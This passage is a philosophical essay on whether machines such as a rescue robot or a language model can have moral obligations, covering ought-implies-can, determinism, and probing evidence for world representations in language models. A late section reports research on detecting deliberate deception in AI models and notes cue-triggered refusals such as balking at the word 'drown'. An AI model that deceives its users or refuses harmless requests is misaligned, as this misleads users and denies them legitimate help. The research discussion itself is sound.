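In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) builds a theory on this kind of ambiguity. Michael Jordan is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so whether "he is tall" is true depends on the conversation. Bradley thinks "ought" works similarly. When we say what someone ought to do, we pick out the best of a range of possibilities, and the purpose of the conversation helps set that range.

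When people deliberate or give advice, they consider only what the agent can do. R. M. Hare imagined a sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast. The sailor can wonder whether he will land in France, but he can't decide whether to. Bradley concludes that the principle is true for the "ought" of deliberation. When people express an ideal, they also consider things the agent can't do, so the principle is false. If a woman on the beach says that she ought to save a swimmer but can't get past the sharks, she may mean, correctly, that his rescue would be the best outcome. When people assign blame, the principle holds unless the agent is to blame for the inability. This explains why the student has no excuse, while a student who spent the month in a coma does.

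Suzuki (2008) proposed a related distinction in *They Ought to Do This, But They Can't*. On this view, some "ought" statements mean only that the agent could and would do the thing if she and her circumstances were free of defects. If the robot's arm jams as it reaches for the child, an onlooker can truly say in this sense that the robot ought to have pulled her out, just as the kettle ought to have boiled.

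People also use "ought" to say that something should happen, whoever brings it about. In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas 2024), the chief accountant of a company has an obligation that its tax return be filed by 5 pm, but she doesn't have to file it herself, because her assistant is allowed to. The owner of the pond might similarly have an obligation that someone or something rescue any child who falls in. The robot can meet that obligation for him without having one of its own.

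These distinctions weaken the link between everyday talk and premise 1. Onlookers who say that the robot ought to go in may be expressing an ideal or talking about the owner's duty, and neither requires anything of the robot's mind. The blocking argument works only if "ought" is used in the sense involved in deliberation or blame.

### How the versions differ in logic

Van Berkel and Lyon set out ten versions of the principle in a logic of agency. Let Oφ mean that φ ought to be the case for the robot, where φ is any statement, such as that the child is safe on the bank. ◇φ means that φ can still come about, and [r]φ means that the robot sees to it that φ. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". Six of the versions look like this when we apply them to the rescue:

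| "Ought" implies | Formula | What it requires at the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Oφ → ¬O¬φ | The robot isn't also required to keep the child off the bank |
| Actual possibility | Oφ → ◇φ | The child can still reach the bank somehow |
| Ability | Oφ → ◇[r]φ | Some choice open to the robot guarantees that she does |
| Violability | Oφ → ◇¬φ | It is still possible that she doesn't |
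| Opportunity | Oφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | Both outcomes are still possible |
| Control | Oφ → (◇[r]φ ∧ ◇[r]¬φ) | The robot can guarantee either outcome |

Actual possibility is too weak to capture an agent's duties. A lunar eclipse is possible, but nobody ought to bring one about. Ability concerns what the agent can do, but in this logic it means that one of the agent's choices guarantees the result. If a gust could tear the float away whatever the robot did, then on this version the robot ought at most to try. Vranas uses a weaker notion of ability, since he says that a chess player can have the ability to beat an opponent who usually beats her. Control is stronger than ability because it also requires that the robot be able to make sure that the child *doesn't* reach the bank.

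Even the control condition requires nothing about what the robot thinks or why it acts. A machine that could secure either outcome at the pond would meet every condition the table sets for the robot, whether or not it had any states with content.

### Four things "can" might mean

Someone who asks whether the robot can do what it ought to do might be asking about any of at least four abilities.

- Physical ability: its arms and float work, and nothing is in the way.
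- Know-how: it can carry out a rescue reliably, and not only by luck.
- Recognition: it can tell that it ought to rescue the child.
- Acting for the moral reason: it can rescue the child because it ought to.

A robot with strong arms but no rescue software has the physical ability without the know-how. Its motors might make the right movements by chance, just as someone who doesn't know chess might happen to make only legal moves. The robot at the pond has both the ability and the know-how, since it can find a child in the water and bring her ashore in different winds and from different starting points.

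The basic form of "ought implies can" requires only physical ability. Vranas's version also requires know-how, which may bring in some intentionality, because some philosophers think that knowing how to do something is knowing facts about it. If they are right, the robot needs thoughts about floats and currents, but not about duty. Vranas doesn't require an agent to know that she can do the thing, since a chess player can beat an opponent she wrongly believes is too strong for her.

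So premise 1 needs a stronger principle than the ability version, because it requires the ability to act for the moral reason. According to premise 2, acting for that reason requires recognition. In the notation above, let φ* mean that the robot brings the child ashore *because it ought to*. The ability version is that Oφ implies ◇[r]φ, whereas premise 1 is that Oφ implies ◇[r]φ*. Premise 1 would follow from the ability version if everyone who ought to rescue a child also ought to do it because they ought to, that is, if Oφ implied Oφ*.

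That further claim is hard to defend. A man who saves a child for a reward has done what he ought to do, even if we think less of him for his motive. The claim also leads to an infinite regress, because if every obligation brings an obligation to act from duty, that second obligation brings a third, and so on. W. D. Ross made an argument of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He also argued that the claim conflicts with "ought implies can", because people can choose what to do but can't choose on the spot which motive they act from.

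Passing the weaker tests doesn't show that the robot has an obligation either. "Ought implies can" makes ability necessary for obligation, not sufficient, and a washing machine can rinse shirts without having a duty to. In *Factualism, Normativism and the Bounds of Normativity*, Besch (2011) argues that applying the principle takes more than facts and logic, because normative considerations affect who counts as able to do what. The choice among these four abilities seems to be an example, since we couldn't learn which of them an obligation requires by inspecting the robot.

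### Whether reasons must be able to guide the agent

The most promising way to strengthen the principle appeals to the purpose of obligations, which is to guide action. It therefore makes sense to advise or urge people to fulfil their obligations, but it is pointless to urge them to do what they can't. A defender of premise 1 can add that it is equally pointless to urge something that can't take advice. If the robot can't treat the fact that it ought to save the child as a reason to do so, then telling it so does no more than pressing a button would, and the obligation can't guide its action.

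Vranas mentions the argument from guidance but doesn't think it establishes even his own version of "ought implies can". The professor in his dialogue with the late student gives one reason for doubt, that morality provided excellent guidance the day before and isn't useless just because it provides none at 8:57. Bradley's distinctions suggest a narrower conclusion, that guidance matters for the "ought" of deliberation, which answers the question "What shall I do?" It's hard to see how that "ought" could apply to a being that can't ask the question in any form.

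The guidance principle also has to allow for ignorance. The lifeguard absorbed in his novel has an obligation to the drowning child, but it can't guide him while he doesn't know about her. Vranas describes someone who has every reason to believe that pressing a button at midnight will prevent a train collision, but inexcusably forgets to press it. In his version the button is broken, so the person had no obligation of the kind that depends on the facts, but is still to blame. If the button worked, the person would have that obligation without thinking about it.

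A defender could say that the lifeguard is able to look up and that the forgetful person is able to remember. It is harder to say that a doctor who never read the warnings about a new drug is able to tell that she ought to take her patient off it. One could trace her fault to the day she threw the warnings away, as Vranas traces the bridegroom's fault to boarding the plane. That explains why she is to blame, but it doesn't show that she has no obligation to stop the drug today. She is physically able to stop it and knows how to, so Vranas's principle gives no reason to deny that she has this obligation.

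Moral ignorance tests the principle further. Suppose a villager's upbringing has left him unable to see that outsiders' children matter. He swims well and is standing by the pond, and the child in the water is an outsider. Most people would say that he ought to save her, and that his failure to see this is part of what is wrong with him.

These cases refute the claim that a being must be able to recognise each of its obligations at the time it has them, but not the more general claim that a being must have the capacity to recognise and act on *some* obligations to have any. The lifeguard, the doctor and the villager all have that capacity. A newborn baby and a kettle lack it and have no duties. This more general claim seems to be the best version of premise 1, and the rescue robot may well fail to meet its condition.

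This requirement is no longer a version of "ought implies can", however, because it concerns who counts as an agent with duties rather than whether an agent can do a particular act. It therefore needs its own support. The argument from guidance provides some, and the nature of blame provides more, because a moral agent has to answer for what it does. Under Bradley's rule for the "ought" of blame, inability excuses an agent unless the agent is at fault for it. If the robot can't recognise duties, it isn't at fault for that inability, because its engineers built it that way, so we could blame them but not the robot.

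People who think outward behaviour is enough can accept this general version of premise 1 if they read "act on" in terms of behaviour, but they still have to reject premise 2.

### What engineers can implement

In engineering, saying that a machine "can" do something often means that somebody could write the program for it. If a machine can do only what someone can implement, and "ought" implies "can", then a moral theory that nobody can implement places no obligations on machines. One might go further and replace the theory with one that a computer can implement. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White names Anthony Beavers and Wendell Wallach among those who have pushed to reinvent traditional ethics in response to the problems of building moral machines.

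The history of the word "thinking" gives a reason for caution. Beavers (2011), in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, recalls Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers says research in computing and cognitive science has encouraged people to treat thinking as a kind of computation, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He accepts that his phone may be smart, for example, but doesn't consider it wise. If "ought" came to cover only what a program can carry out, it might likewise lose some of its current meaning.

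"Ought implies can" doesn't support such a change. If no engineer can write a program that weighs a promise against a life, it follows at most that machines that run on programs have no obligation to weigh the two. People can weigh them and still ought to.

Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that the halting problem puts human-like moral reasoning out of reach of machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up, and that such machines therefore cannot be moral agents. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Turing proved that no single program can do this in every case. But his result doesn't stop a program from answering a particular question, such as whether to rescue a child, and engineers can set a time limit after which a robot acts on its best answer so far. People can't solve the halting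 problem in general either, so if morality required solving it, "ought implies can" would release people from moral obligations as well as machines.

### Whether a program could do otherwise

Some people will object that the robot fails even the plain principle. An ordinary computer with the same software, stored data and inputs does the same thing every time. If the robot stayed in its dock while the child drowned, it was always going to stay there in those exact circumstances. They conclude that it couldn't have gone in, so it had no obligation to.

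Ishtiyaque Haji has made this argument about everyone. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and Haji thinks that if it is true, nobody has any obligations. Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, “Ought” Implies “Can” and Moral Obligation*, examines the steps. Haji's "can" is demanding. An agent must have the opportunity to do the thing and be physically and psychologically able to do it, and the result must not be strictly out of her control. A beginner who hits a hole in one by a fluke doesn't have the required control, and a person whose phobia keeps her out of the water isn't psychologically able to save a drowning child. (Vranas doesn't count psychological obstacles of this kind as inability.)

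Elzein restates the first part of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, no agent can ever act otherwise than she does.
2. No agent has an obligation to do what she cannot do.
3. So if determinism is true, no agent ever has an obligation to act otherwise than she does.

This leaves many obligations in place. A robot that goes in and saves the child may have had an obligation to save her. Only the robot that stays in its dock had none. The result is odd, because it means that everyone fulfils every obligation they have.

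Haji needs a further principle to reach that conclusion, that "ought" implies "able *not* to". Elzein rejects it. She says that she is psychologically incapable of taking a chainsaw to a healthy child's arms, yet she clearly has an obligation not to. "Ought implies can" appeals to us because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, and it isn't unreasonable in the same way to demand what someone will do anyway. The same is true of other kinds of reasons. A starving person may have no reason to eat if they can't, but they still have a good reason to eat if they can't resist doing so.

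White reports a dilemma that Ryan Tonkens posed for machine ethics in 2009. A Kantian moral agent has to be free, but engineers want machines that are perfectly ethical, not just reliably so. The dilemma is less severe if Elzein is right, because a machine that couldn't do wrong might still have duties.

Elzein argues that the weaker conclusion, that there are no unfulfilled obligations, makes little difference to moral deliberation. A woman deciding whether to wade in doesn't yet know what she will do, so determinism gives her no reason to rule out either option. The conclusion matters more when people assign blame afterwards. Engineers could replay the robot's logs and show that it would have stayed in its dock every time. But if determinism is true, the lifeguard would in principle also have done the same thing every time, so the objection applies to machines alone only if human choices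 are undetermined. Adding a random number generator to the robot wouldn't help, because the robot wouldn't control a random result.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that anything with free will acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has states of this kind that make a difference to what it does. He thinks we should judge all three conditions at the level at which we explain something as an agent, and that we have been looking for alternatives at the wrong level. Political scientists, for example, explain a vote by saying that the voter had several parties to choose from and preferred one. They don't ask whether the state of her brain that morning left only one result possible.

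An observer might use the same method to explain that the robot could have gone round the fallen tree on either side and chose the left because the child was drifting that way. The robot's goal makes the difference if the robot would still have gone in under slightly different conditions with the goal, but would have stayed put without it. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of real options, just as he treats explanatory success as evidence of agency. He doesn't try to prove that any current system has free will.

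A critic can reply that this description of the robot is just too coarse to show that its path was fixed. At the level of its circuits there was only one possible next step, and describing the robot as choosing doesn't add another. List accepts that free will requires real alternatives, so he can't answer, as some philosophers do, that it doesn't. He has to hold that what is possible for an agent depends on facts about it as an agent, and not on every detail of its hardware. Whether that is enough for moral responsibility is as controversial for people as for robots.

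The condition about beliefs and desires is the important one for the blocking argument. If the robot has beliefs and desires that control what it does, then on List's account it can have alternatives in the same sense that people do, even though its software is deterministic. If it has none, it doesn't choose anything, and making its circuits less predictable wouldn't change that.

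## Whether language models have states about the world

If the rescue robot's controller is a language model, it will probably answer fluently when someone asks where the pond is, how long a child can survive under water or what a bystander ought to do. According to most theories of content, fluency alone doesn't settle whether the answer means anything to the system that produced it. On several of them, this depends on how the model's inner states relate to things outside it and how training produced those states, both of which researchers can investigate.

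### What goes on inside a language model

A language model predicts one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a text of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To calculate these probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer recalculates them based on the surrounding text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024) gives the example of "play", which gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Training to predict the next token shapes these vectors, and nobody decides what the numbers stand for. But words that occur in similar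 contexts call for similar predictions, so their vectors tend to end up close together.

### The vector grounding problem

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

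Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat this as a new version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem, with vectors in place of symbols. They find that people use "grounding" for five different things. A representation of dogs might have any of these:

- Referential grounding: it is connected to dogs themselves.
- Sensorimotor grounding: it is connected to the system's representations of how dogs look, sound and feel.
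- Relational grounding: it is connected to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding: two speakers adjust to each other until they both use it for the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding: it is connected to a stored body of facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding would solve the problem, because the other kinds, including Harnad's own solution, connect representations to more representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. The network would connect "dog" with barking and fur, but like a language model it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that sensory data is not sufficient for referential grounding, and perhaps not necessary.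 Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Their own solution draws on the causal and teleosemantic theories. It requires that a state carry information about something in the world and have a history of learning or selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

A model trained on text could meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. Williams raises the difficulty that people often write "coconut" when there are no coconuts around, or when they are making up a story. Text is therefore a poor guide to whether a coconut is present. It is a better guide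 to general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, so the indirect chain seems more plausible for general knowledge than for knowledge of what is happening now. A text-only controller might have states about ponds in general but none about the child in this one.

For the second condition, they appeal mainly to training on feedback. People rank a model's answers by norms such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, not only on other text. If this training preserves a state because that state helps produce true answers, the state has a function that it can fail to perform, so it can misrepresent.

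Schüle doubts that feedback training makes this much difference. In his view, it controls a model's output without significantly changing its internal representations, and earlier models had similar abilities before developers used it. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state can gain a function without changing, as a penguin's wings did when they became useful for swimming. The state's function depends on why it is still there. Evidence about the training itself would be needed to show that training kept the state *because* it led to true answers, and didn't simply leave it alone. A further problem is that raters may reward what seems true to them, as Williams's case of the moved Polish capital illustrates.

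### A game board inside a network

The most detailed evidence comes from a much simpler model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. The model's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The transcripts listed only the moves, and didn't show the board or state the rules or which squares were next to each other.

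After Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The model had not just memorised games. They trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

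To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that take the network's vectors as input and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. A probe trained on the vectors of an untrained network misclassified about 26%, which is still much better than the 47% error rate from always guessing "empty". Even a network with random connections preserves some information about the moves, so a successful probe may reveal very little about what a network has learned.

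A second reason for caution is that a system can contain information it doesn't use. People can tell a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't use the rings to track its age. Likewise, someone might work out how long the rescue robot has been in the water from the temperature of its casing, even if its software never uses that temperature. Decoding a state shows that the network contains the information, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the state and see what happens.

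Li and colleagues did this by changing the vectors in the middle of a calculation. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on a certain square. They repeatedly adjusted the vector x as follows, until the probe reported a board B′ on which that disc was black and everything else was the same:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They made the same change in the later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier, unaltered information. Then they had the model predict the next moves. If the model uses the representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on B′, even though its input transcript hasn't changed.

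The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues counted the legal squares the model missed and the illegal ones it picked. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were judged against the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, they created positions that no legal game could reach, so these could not have appeared in its training data. The average was then 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

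Li and colleagues had found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, showed that these probes work well if they look for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The network records this rather than directly recording whether the disc is black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes are over 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards and describes a two-step process in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

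*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the result to hearing an unseen listener keep calling out legal moves during your game, then discovering that the listener has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the listener was following the game and basing the calls on the grid. The comparison works for the board, but most of the games in the training data were never played on a real board, and the list of moves completely determines the position. The experiment shows that a network can get from the surface patterns of its text to the structure that produced them, but not that it can represent something its text leaves open or gets wrong, as a text about a real pond might.

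### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for states about the actual world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then looked for a table of weights W that would turn the vectors A into the true latitudes and longitudes Y. The best table minimises

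‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by memorising its examples. On places the probe had not seen, R², the share of the variation in location that the probe explains, was 0.911 for the largest model, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.864 for places in the United States, but only 0.359 for places in New York City. The same method estimated when historical figures died (R² of 0.835) and when songs, films and books appeared (0.885).

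A probe can contain information about the world that the model lacks. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training examples where the countries are, put every place near the middle of its country, and score well. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not in exactly the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the map belongs to the model, and acknowledge that the model might instead use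 a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

They also say that successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, they looked for individual neurons that respond to place or time, and intervened on them. They regard the results as strong evidence of use. But the Othello experiments demonstrate use more clearly, because the rules of the game determine exactly which predictions should change when a disc changes.

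### What the vectors correspond to

Williams thinks people conclude too quickly from structural correspondences like these that a model represents the world. He discusses a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that in several language models, the more similar two colours are, the more similar the vectors for their names tend to be.

Such a match might be a coincidence. Williams also describes a subtler possibility, in which the vectors mirror patterns in the *language*, and these happen to mirror the colours because people use the words for similar colours in similar sentences. The patterns in the language might then explain the model's success. Likewise, a model might place two towns close together because writers often mention them together.

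To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where text and the world disagree, as they do about the moved Polish capital. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes can't distinguish between the explanations, because what books say about most famous places is correct. Williams considers it an open empirical question whether text-based models succeed by exploiting a correspondence with the world itself.

The theories therefore take different things from the same experiments:

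| Theory | If researchers can decode a state | If changing the state also changes the output as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske on information | It carries information, provided that the match is lawful and has no exceptions | It may also guide what the system does |
| Fodor | Its content depends on which of its causal connections depend on which | Experimenters have a way to test some of those connections |
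| Shea | It has a relation to the world that the system could use | It has content, if success through that relation is why training kept it |
| Brandom | It says nothing until the system can give and answer for reasons | It may help to explain how a system could learn to do so |
| Dennett | It may help to explain a pattern in behaviour | The pattern is easier to predict in new situations |
| Searle | It means something to the researchers, not to the model | The same |

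Under Shea's theory, the altered Othello states are a good example of misrepresentation. The model receives the moves of one game, but its inner state matches a different game, which explains which wrong moves it predicts. The experiment would not change Searle's view, because a person could do the same arithmetic, including the alteration, without knowing it had anything to do with a game.

In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say they think the Othello results show that prediction alone can sometimes be enough for referential grounding, at least in domains with strict rules. They also caution that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, which the discovery about "mine" and "yours" supports. Researchers who look only for their own categories may wrongly conclude that an unfamiliar state is missing.

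The post also argues that a language model doesn't gain new contents just because engineers attach it to a body that carries out its commands. But newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, the robot's position and its movements together. This training preserves some states because they help the robot bring about a certain result. The case that a rescue robot has states about the child in front of it is therefore stronger if the robot was trained this way than if its language model learned only from text.

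### Whether the outputs mean anything

Even if a model's inner states are about the world, it doesn't follow that its sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

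Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples. A woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. But most people would agree that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old if Sita means "for his age". They then extend the point to all words. They argue that any sounds or marks could mean endlessly many things under different conventions, and that it takes a speaker's intention to settle which convention applies. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but only footwear in Canada.

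A common reply is that models borrow their reference from the people who wrote their training data, as a person can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people sometimes defer in this way, but they think it is rare. For example, if Sita overhears someone mention a bat and repeats the remark without knowing which kind of bat, what she reports depends on what the first speaker meant.

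Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is plausible for ambiguous sentences, but their second is less secure. They rest it partly on the claim that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. Also, because a model's vectors depend on context, its internal state for "bat" may differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. If changing that difference changed how the model continued the text, the difference would play part of the role that Sita's belief plays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that it still isn't an *intention* to tell anyone anything. That is fair, but then their argument is about speech, whereas the blocking argument concerns what a robot can think. A rescue robot's "I ought to save her" could be meaningless as an assertion even if some state inside the robot was about the child.

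Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to avoid an all-or-nothing answer. He treats reference as a structure of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses, which he calls a referential profile, rather than as a link between one word and one thing. We can't inspect another person's private link to Paris, so we judge that she is talking about Paris because she can answer questions about it, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Human profiles also include perception, memories of particular events and responsibility to other people. A model has none of these, but it may have a thinner profile, acquired through training on language that comes from people's dealings with the world. As indirect evidence that models contain such profiles, he cites research that has found features for particular entities, neurons linked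 to facts and vector directions related to emotions.

He calls this kind of reference "derivative". Derived intentionality is slightly different, because it lasts only as long as people use or interpret a thing in a certain way. A daughter's knowledge of uranium derives from her teachers, but it doesn't depend on how they interpret her afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same distinction between how a state got its meaning and whether the meaning is its own. So premise 3 of the blocking argument doesn't automatically exclude reference that comes from other people's words. However, Rhee's position leaves unclear how much of a profile a system needs before its states are really about something.

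### Whether a model has the concept of wrong

The evidence about boards and cities doesn't carry over directly to moral words. Researchers can check a probe for a city's latitude against an atlas, but they have no comparable reference for which actions are wrong. If they train a probe on actions that people have labelled "wrong", it may detect whether an action causes harm, whether most people disapprove of it, or whether writers usually describe it in angry language.

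Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that words such as "and" and "or" may get their whole meaning from their relations to other words, which text could supply. If "ought" were like this, a model could learn its meaning from the inferences people draw, such as that someone who ought to save a child is permitted to do so and does wrong by walking away. But a person who thinks she ought to do something usually also treats this as bearing on what *she* is to do, and skill with the inferences doesn't guarantee that.

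Raters also judge answers by moral norms such as harmlessness, but feedback training may still give a model states that track what raters disapprove of rather than what is harmful, since either would do equally well in training. This problem is worse for moral norms than for facts. A map can show that raters are wrong about the capital of Poland, but when they are wrong about what is harmful or unjust, it is much harder to say what, apart from their approval, could have shaped the model's states.

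Models' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they apply moral words consistently. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Cheung and colleagues compared several language models with people from the United States on realistic moral dilemmas. People often show an omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when that has worse results, and the models showed it more strongly. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say that the robot shouldn't leave its dock and, when asked the question the other way round, that it shouldn't stay there. Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, and traced them to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. This finding is awkward for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who rely on feedback training to ground a model's states.

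The theories differ about how much this inconsistency matters. For Dennett, a system whose verdict on a dilemma reverses with the wording has no definite belief about that dilemma, though it may have one about cases where its answers stay the same. A follower of Brandom would ask whether the model withdraws one of its answers when someone points out the conflict. On Shea's theory, the wording might interfere with a state that otherwise tracks something moral, or there might be no such state and the answers might come from many separate learned patterns. We could find out which only by examining the model's internal workings. For Searle, consistent answers would be no better evidence of understanding than inconsistent ones.

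Neither consistency nor inconsistency in a model's moral verdicts proves whether it has the concept of wrong. People contradict themselves about morality while knowing what the word means. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that better performance might make users more inclined to see a mind that isn't there. That is a good reason not to rely on conversation alone, but consistency is still some evidence. If a verdict stays the same when the wording changes, but shifts when the morally relevant facts change, it is less plausible that the model responds only to wording.

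In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how to distinguish deliberate deception from a learned response. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Seeing what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical can help us tell which. They note a similar difference among models' refusals of harmful requests. Some seem to involve careful reasoning about the request, while others seem to be reactions to a particular cue. If the robot's controller refuses to "drown" a spreadsheet in data, it is probably reacting to the word "drown" rather than to anything wrong with the request.

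### How easily the context changes the answer

These tests assume that there is some fact about what a model believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind study how to detect when a model deliberately deceives someone. They need examples of a model saying what it doesn't believe, and found these surprisingly hard to identify. A prompt intended to pressure a model to lie can instead seem to change what it believes. Suppose a controller says in one conversation that the pond is two metres deep. In another, after reading a long story in which the pond is shallow, it says half a metre. It might be lying the second time, or it might have accepted the story.

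Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes or intends. Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in an invented scenario, and it is unclear whether a model that goes along is trying to produce a false belief or just following instructions to play a character. We can find out what an actor really thinks when she is outside the theatre, but there may be no comparable setting for a model, because much of what it does is continue the text it has been given. Smith and colleagues say that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no determinate answer.

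Theories that look for content inside the system can draw on more than a transcript. A model's connections stay the same between conversations unless someone trains it again, whereas its vectors change with every token. Features of the connections might therefore correspond to lasting knowledge, such as where Paris is, and the vectors to what the model is representing at the moment. A story about a shallow pond would then change the vectors but not the connections. We would have to decide which of the two matters more before calling this a change of belief, and we can't settle that by looking to human psychology, because people rarely lose all trace of a conversation when it ends.

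This instability wouldn't by itself prevent a machine from grasping an obligation. The woman who waded in after the doll really did think she ought to save a child, even though the thought lasted only a few seconds. But for a rescue robot we would need to know which part of the system had the thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about systems that combine language models with memory, tools and planning software. If the language model produces "save the child" and a separate planner steers the robot, the state that represents the duty and the state that moves the arms may belong to different components, with different training histories and contents.

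## Whether a designed system can have aims of its own

A state inside the rescue robot could be about the child without the robot wanting anything. To act on an obligation, the robot would also need an aim of its own that moves it to act. Its owner might have bought it to lower the insurance premium on the pond, but that is the owner's purpose, and nothing in the robot need correspond to it. A float also has a purpose in this sense, though it has no aim. If the robot had its own aim, this would show in how it works. It would keep steering towards a certain result, such as getting the child onto the bank, when something got in its way.

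### Beliefs, desires and which should fit which

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by asking what has to change when a state and the world don't match. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list. The man's mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing his list. A belief is like the detective's list because it is meant to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because the world is meant to fit it.

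Shea's power-seeking device has a simple version of both. Its register r is supposed to match its position, and its wheels turn until its position matches the target t. The target is the closest thing the device has to a desire, though a very minimal one, because the device can't weigh t against anything else or give it up.

### A computer that kills

Thomas Powers argued in 2013 that computers could in principle act for reasons of their own. He starts from Donald Davidson's account, in which a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that one's act will be of that kind. For example, Smith wants to seem warm and believes that hugging Jones will achieve this. The desire and belief explain the hug if they cause it. Powers adds that an agent is a moral agent if, by acting from its own reasons, it harms or benefits a being whose treatment matters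 morally.

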